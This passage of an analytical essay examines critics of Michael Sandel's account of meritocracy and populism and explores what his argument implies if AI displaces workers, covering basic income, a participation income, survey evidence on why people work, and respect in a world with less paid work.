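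He then distinguishes protest against injustice from protest against humiliation. People protesting against injustice complain that the winners cheated, while those protesting against humiliation resent the winners but also suspect that they themselves lacked the talent or drive to succeed. Sandel thinks Trump drew on this mixture of resentment and self-doubt. That mixture would explain how someone could believe in hard work and still hate the people it has supposedly rewarded.

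Sandel's darkest evidence of self-doubt comes from the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who coined the term "deaths of despair" for deaths from suicide, drug overdoses and alcohol. They found that the increase in these deaths in the United States was concentrated among people without a college degree. Sandel says this finding "uncannily tracks" the growth of working-class belief in meritocracy.

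Two trends that rise together are weak evidence that one caused the other. Case and Deaton also blame the drug companies that sold opioids so freely and the cost of American health care. Mijs found that belief in hard work was growing in Britain too, but Britain as a whole has had nothing like the American increase in overdose deaths. The deaths show that Americans without degrees have suffered in ways that average incomes conceal. We can't infer from them that the victims blamed themselves for failing to rise, and we can infer little about how the survivors voted.

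Sandel's reply reconciles his theory with Mijs's data, but he could have reconciled it with the opposite data too. If working-class faith in hard work had fallen, he could have said that people had stopped believing in meritocracy and turned against those who promoted it. Testing the theory would require a prediction about individuals. Suppose two machinists lose the same job and the same income, but one believes that hard work decides who gets ahead and the other believes the rich have rigged the system. On Sandel's account, the first should feel more shame, and that shame should make him more likely to support populists. If populists instead gain mainly among people who think the system is rigged, and shame makes no difference, that would count against Sandel's account. It would also suggest that fairer competition might reduce the resentment, which Sandel denies.

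In a 2013 survey of 21 countries, Gidron and Hall found that people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder were more likely to agree that one has to be corrupt to get ahead. This is the outward-looking complaint that Sandel associates with injustice, so it counts somewhat against him. It doesn't refute him, because people can believe both that hard work usually pays and that the people at the top cheated. Kuppens and colleagues found that the least educated people do not favor their own group, which gives him some support. We still lack a study that measures belief in meritocracy, shame and voting in the same people over several years.

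### Privileged populists

In *The Harvard Supremacy*, his review of the book, the Labour politician Andrew Adonis asks why a revolt against meritocracy in Britain was led by Boris Johnson, who went to Eton on a scholarship and studied classics at Oxford. He calls the politics of Trump and Johnson "super-elite populism masquerading as anti-elitism". He also points to highly educated leaders who held off populists. Emmanuel Macron, a graduate of France's elite school for civil servants, beat the National Front in 2017, and Angela Merkel, a trained scientist, was still popular after fifteen years as chancellor. Adonis concludes that good leadership holds populists back and poor leadership helps them.

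Later events have weakened these examples. Macron lost his parliamentary majority in 2022, and the far-right Alternative for Germany won more than a fifth of the vote in 2025. The objection about Johnson and Trump also has a weakness, since voters can think a leader is on their side without resembling him. In the prologue, Sandel argues that Trump's policies did little for working people, but that his hostility to political and cultural elites matched their own. Still, Johnson's success makes it unlikely that voters object to elite degrees as such. They may object only to graduates who seem to look down on them, a narrower claim than some of Sandel's language about credentials suggests.

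Adonis argues more convincingly that Western societies have never been very meritocratic. He says wealthy elites run them and let in a few lucky and motivated poor people. Sandel's own account of university admissions gives plenty of evidence for this. If voters are angry about this, they want the meritocracy that politicians promised them, and Sandel is wrong to think that keeping the promise would make them angrier.

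### Open trade in Scandinavia

Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the Financial Times, was once a teaching fellow on Sandel's Harvard course. In *The pessimist who became a prophet* (2026), he says that Sandel and other critics tend to treat globalization, financialization and faith in markets as a single flawed system. But Scandinavia and other parts of Europe have kept their economies open while doing much more to hold their societies together, so Sandbu wonders whether Sandel relies too heavily on the American experience. Sandel did not push back hard, and answered mainly that Europe has populist insurgencies too.

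Sandel could have made more of this answer. The Danish People's Party won 21 percent of the vote in 2015 and the Sweden Democrats won over 20 percent in 2022, in countries with some of the world's most generous welfare states. Open trade with good social protection evidently does not keep populist parties small, as one would expect if people want something besides a fair share of income. But these parties are also a problem for Sandel, unless Scandinavian politicians too taught people without degrees to blame themselves. They may have, since Sandbu notes that the Nordic labor parties soon followed Clinton and Blair towards the market. However, both populist parties campaigned mainly against immigration, and bigotry or a sense of cultural threat explains that at least as well as Sandel's account does.

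## What the argument implies if AI displaces workers

Sandel finished *The Tyranny of Merit* before chatbots could do office work, but he has discussed AI in later conversations. In June 2025 he appeared on a podcast with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. According to the center's summary of the episode, *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025), Sandel argued that AI-driven abundance could deepen inequality and leave society hollow. He also asked what it means to be human when people lose their working role, and whether democracy can survive if productivity becomes its only goal. The summary compares AI to globalization, which also came with promises of shared prosperity.

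Sandel went further in a March 2026 interview with Acemoglu. He credits Acemoglu's research with showing him that technology need not be inevitable, because people choose which technologies to develop. Defenders of globalization, he recalled, used to say that trade policy was political but technology was inevitable. Sandel expects innovation to move toward automation if venture capitalists set the priorities, but it could concentrate on making workers more productive if other social aims shaped it. Citizens should therefore debate what technology is for, as well as what counts as a valuable contribution.

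This gives Sandel an answer to a problem with his book, in which he blamed politicians for trade agreements but said little about robots. If the direction of technology is also a choice, leaders who told workers automation was unavoidable made the same mistake as those who compared globalization to the weather.

An MIT Sloan article gives an economic reason not to let the market decide which technologies get developed. Much of the benefit of an innovation goes to people other than the innovator, so private profit is a poor guide to its value. Strictly, this shows only that companies innovate too little. It would also show that they develop the wrong technologies if the effects they ignore were better for some technologies than for others. Sandel's argument suggests one such effect, since a company that automates a job saves the wage but doesn't bear the worker's loss of esteem.

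The two kinds of technology are harder to tell apart than the interview implies. For example, a hospital could buy software that lets nurses diagnose conditions that used to require a doctor. The software would make the nurses more productive but take work away from doctors. A tool that doubles what each paralegal can do may lead a law firm to hire more paralegals or to dismiss half of them, depending on how much more legal work its clients want. Citizens could still favor some uses over others, but they could not decide which to favor from the product alone.

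Acemoglu agreed about the choice but asked whether there was time to make it. He said AI is currently moving toward automation and helping a few people take over the public square. Sandel conceded that "we are not effectively steering AI in a democratic direction". He did not propose a policy for steering it, although his 2020 proposal to cut payroll tax would help a little. Employers pay the tax on workers but not on software, so cutting it would make people cheaper to employ relative to machines. It would not resolve Acemoglu's concern about the public square, because citizens would still have to hold much of this debate on platforms owned by the companies under discussion.

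### Basic income and the "economy of grace"

If AI displaces many workers, the most familiar remedy is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Sandel is not an outright opponent of it, though he is easily mistaken for one. In the 2026 interview, Acemoglu, not Sandel, said that a basic income, or shares in technology companies, "would not necessarily restore contributive justice or revive civic life". Sandel's reply was about the direction of technology and did not mention payments.

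In a 2022 reply to his critics, Sandel discussed an "economy of grace" proposed by two of them, Victor Tan Chen and Timothy Bland. The word "grace" comes from the Christian idea of an unearned gift. Their proposal could include a basic income, a government job guarantee or a "participation income" for everyone who contributes through paid work, training, caregiving or volunteering. Chen and Bland would also periodically erase bad credit ratings and criminal records so that people could start again. Sandel called the idea an "appealing and suggestive alternative" to the harsh ethic of success, but he did not say which of the three forms of support he preferred.

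Chen and Bland want to distribute much of the nation's wealth "without thought to deservingness", which fits Sandel's argument that nobody deserves what the market pays them. But contributive justice requires that people win esteem for something they do, and a payment that everyone receives cannot recognize any one person's contribution. A basic income could still help people contribute, for instance by letting a man leave his job to look after his mother, but he would still depend on his neighbors for esteem.

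A participation income comes closer to what Sandel wants because it publicly recognizes unpaid care as a contribution. However, an official must decide what qualifies. Looking after a sick parent would surely count, but the official would also have to rule on harder cases, such as a man who plays guitar in a park or a woman who says she is training for a career that AI has just taken over.

In the same reply, Sandel was surprisingly relaxed about a future with less paid work. The sociologists Veronika Tašner and Slavko Gaber had speculated that as technology reduces the need for wage labor, schools could stop preparing children mainly for jobs and prepare them for other parts of life. Sandel called this "a humane and hopeful vision". He sounded less relaxed in the 2025 podcast, but the two views are consistent if he fears losing the chance to contribute rather than losing wage labor itself.

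### Would people leave their jobs for a guaranteed income?

Julian Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs is affiliated with Oxford and with Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. DeepMind builds AI and so has an interest in the answers, though Jacobs's warning that income may not make up for lost work does little to promote AI.

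Jacobs sorted workers by what mainly attaches them to their jobs:

| Main motive | What these workers value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning or a feeling of contributing to society | One-third |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community | Belonging and the chance to socialize | 23% |
| Status | Recognition and prestige | 17% |

Only about a quarter work mainly for the money, which supports Sandel's claim that people want more from work than income. The shares also differ little between white-collar and blue-collar workers or between income levels, so it is not only professionals who care about more than pay. But status, the motive closest to the esteem Sandel writes about, is the least common of the four. The intrinsic group combines people who want to contribute to society with people who enjoy learning, so the table does not show how many are motivated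 by contributing.

Eighty-one percent of respondents also said they were satisfied with their jobs, which is some evidence against Sandel's claim that work has lost its dignity. But a bus driver can like the job and still think that professionals look down on it, and a question about satisfaction does not measure that.

Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs, with options rising in steps of ten percentage points to 120 percent of their current salary. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary, and many would take less. The median was 70 percent for workers motivated by money and 80 percent for those who valued the job for its own sake, so even a typical worker in the second group would give up a fifth of their income to leave. After adjusting for income, occupation and country, Jacobs found that the average difference between the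 two groups was only about two percentage points, or five to six when he accounted for people who refused every offer.

One-fifth of workers refused every offer, including the one that would have raised their income by 20 percent. Those who refused included 21 percent of low earners and 22 percent of high earners, and 17 percent of blue-collar workers compared with 21 percent of white-collar workers. Acemoglu is probably right that payments would not be enough for these people.

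The majority's answers are weaker evidence against Sandel than they look. Someone who accepts an offer to leave has made a choice, and nobody has told them that a machine does their work better. They may also be imagining retirement in a society where most people still work and they can always go back. Jacobs found that people who valued their jobs for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would take up volunteering or something like work if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their current job. This suggests they would miss contributing more than they would miss the job. Still, these are answers to a hypothetical question, and few respondents can have lived for long without needing to work.

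### When graduates lose their jobs

Sandel wrote about people who had been told to go to college and had not gone, but AI may now threaten people who took that advice. Their losses may be harder to see than those of factory workers. When a factory closes, everyone in town knows why the workers lost their jobs. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, a graduate who sends out two hundred applications and hears nothing may well conclude that other applicants were better.

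Sandel did not discuss displaced graduates in the interview with Acemoglu, so the predictions about them come from other writers. Tom De Luca draws directly on Sandel's account of humiliation in *The Coming Hyper-Meritocracy* (2026), published in the Catholic magazine Commonweal. He predicts that if AI causes widespread job losses, a shrinking elite will still succeed and credit its own merit, while the politics of humiliation spreads to the well educated. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who worries that half of entry-level white-collar jobs are at risk in fields such as law and finance. De Luca expects a populist revolt against both the ideal of meritocracy and the leaders of industry. He takes his warning partly from the political theorist John Schaar, who wrote in 1967 that the losers of a fair race have only themselves to blame.

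But graduates who lose out to AI would have something else to blame. In Sandel's terms, they might protest against injustice, because companies had broken a promise or trained machines on their work, without doubting their own talent. Factory workers could also blame an outside cause, but on Sandel's account they still felt humiliated because politicians told them the solution was to get an education. De Luca's prediction may therefore depend on whether politicians now tell graduates that those who learn to use AI will be fine, which would repeat the rhetoric of rising with a different skill.

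Matt Bruenig (2026), in *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, hopes for the opposite. He argues that what counts as merit depends on the technology of the time. Physical strength was once a large part of it, until machines took over heavy labor and intelligence became more valuable. For a few dollars, AI can already do coding that used to earn programmers a great deal of money. If the same happens to other highly paid work, intelligence could become worth as little as a talent for multiplying four-digit numbers in one's head. People would then find it hard to believe that being clever entitles them to twenty times someone else's income.

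Acemoglu said that a physically stronger man might have dominated a more intellectually gifted one in another age, which applies Sandel's argument about LeBron James in Renaissance Florence to lawyers and programmers. The argument is weaker as a prediction, and Bruenig's own history is evidence against it. When machines made strength less valuable, people began to rank one another by intelligence instead. He admits that some other marker could replace intelligence and leave society just as unequal. The belief that people deserve what they earn has survived the objections of Hayek and Rawls, and the owners of AI companies could easily adopt it.

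De Luca and Bruenig may be describing different stages. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, distinguish two futures. In the first, the kinds of expertise that pay well keep changing, and in the second, machines strip human expertise of its economic value. De Luca's elite could exist in the first, since a few people would still have rare and valuable skills. Bruenig's hope requires something close to the second, where Autor and Thompson say the main challenge would be to keep democracy stable without a labor market that gives most adults the prospect of a good income.

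Early evidence slightly favors Bruenig. In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) report that generative AI has so far raised the productivity of less-skilled workers more than that of highly skilled ones. They also describe evidence that computers increased inequality by education while reducing it by cognitive ability. This combination is uncomfortable for meritocrats because it suggests that employers paid more for the degree as raw ability came to matter less. But the studies of generative AI mostly observed people using it as an assistant, so they provide little evidence about what happens to less-skilled or highly skilled workers once AI does the whole job.

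The economist Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman, who interviewed Sandel in 2021, are more concerned with ownership. In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), they describe a class of Americans in the top tenth by income from work, by income from capital and by total income. This class makes up about 30 percent of the top tenth, or 3 percent of the population, and its share has grown since the early 1980s. In Mexico the share is below 1 percent, because the rich there mostly do not work for wages, and well-paid doctors and lawyers do not own enough capital. Milanović and Gilman think AI is about to test this class by changing the relationship between capital and labor.

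Their figures suggest how AI could divide the people Sandel calls winners. A senior partner at a law firm who loses her salary would still have her investments, which might even gain from automation. A new graduate with student loans would have neither a salary nor investments, and could no longer count on earning enough to join the owning class. The partner's position would also become harder to defend as a reward for merit. She can say she earned her salary by working long hours, but that claim is less convincing for dividends from a company that employs almost nobody.

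### Esteem without jobs

If AI ended most paid work and governments shared the proceeds fairly, people would still want respect. Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, asks where they would get it. She agrees with Sandel that respect matters more than most economists allow, but denies that people need work to lead meaningful lives, since for most of history they found meaning elsewhere. In her view, a modern job provides money and a way to earn respect for what one does rather than for who one is or whom one knows. She fears that without jobs, people would go back to getting respect from their families and groups.

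Collier looks for evidence in societies where work gave people little status. At the court of Louis XIV, the duke of Saint-Simon spent much of his life on disputes over rank, including whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. In the Italian American West End of Boston in the 1950s, men had jobs but took no particular pride in them. Their standing came from a close circle of relatives and old friends, which was warm but strict. Other children might bully a boy for doing too well at school. Residents distrusted anyone who tried to lead, and failed to organize when the city decided to demolish their neighborhood.

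These cases show that close communities can give their members a strong sense of belonging and still leave them little freedom. They do not show that a world without jobs would be clannish. Saint-Simon lived under an absolute monarch who controlled every favor, and the West Enders were poor people with good reason to distrust institutions. Collier grants that a life without work does not inevitably produce people like the courtiers, and that ambitious West Enders had already moved away.

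This is a problem for Sandel because he hopes for a revival of community. Acemoglu pointed out in the interview that some religious communities make it hard for young members to leave and that others are hostile to gay people. Sandel admitted that community has a dark side and that "there is no easy resolution". He suggested keeping communities open to argument, and he also wants more parks, libraries, public pools and other places where people of different classes meet. Such places might make a society without jobs less clannish, but they do not give people a reason to respect one another's achievements, as a workplace can.

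Respect for a job well done is a form of respect for merit, and Collier's examples suggest that people may come to be respected for their birth instead, an ironic result for a critic of meritocracy. Sandel could answer that he objects to the winners' belief that they deserve their rewards, not to admiration for good work, which is consistent with what he says about surgeons. He would then have as much reason as any meritocrat to worry about a world where people can no longer earn respect by being good at something useful.

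Collier also gives a discouraging example of volunteering, the obvious substitute. In a 1984 study, the sociologist Susan Ostrander found that upper-class women in a Midwestern city spent much of their time raising money for operas, hospitals and charities. Several doubted that this achieved much. One said that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying", and seemed embarrassed by the admission.

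Governments could create the same illusion on a larger scale. In *Three More Thoughts on AI* (2026), the original version of his essay, Bruenig imagines a rich automated society that sets up essentially fake jobs for people who like working. He sees no harm in this as a hobby, like playing a trucking simulator, but he dreads a majority that makes everyone take part because it still believes that income must be deserved. Sandel has a different reason to object, which is that a fake job meets nobody's needs. A job guarantee would therefore satisfy contributive justice only if people still needed things from one another that machines could not provide as well. These may include care for the old and the very young, which Sandel already thinks society pays and honors too little.
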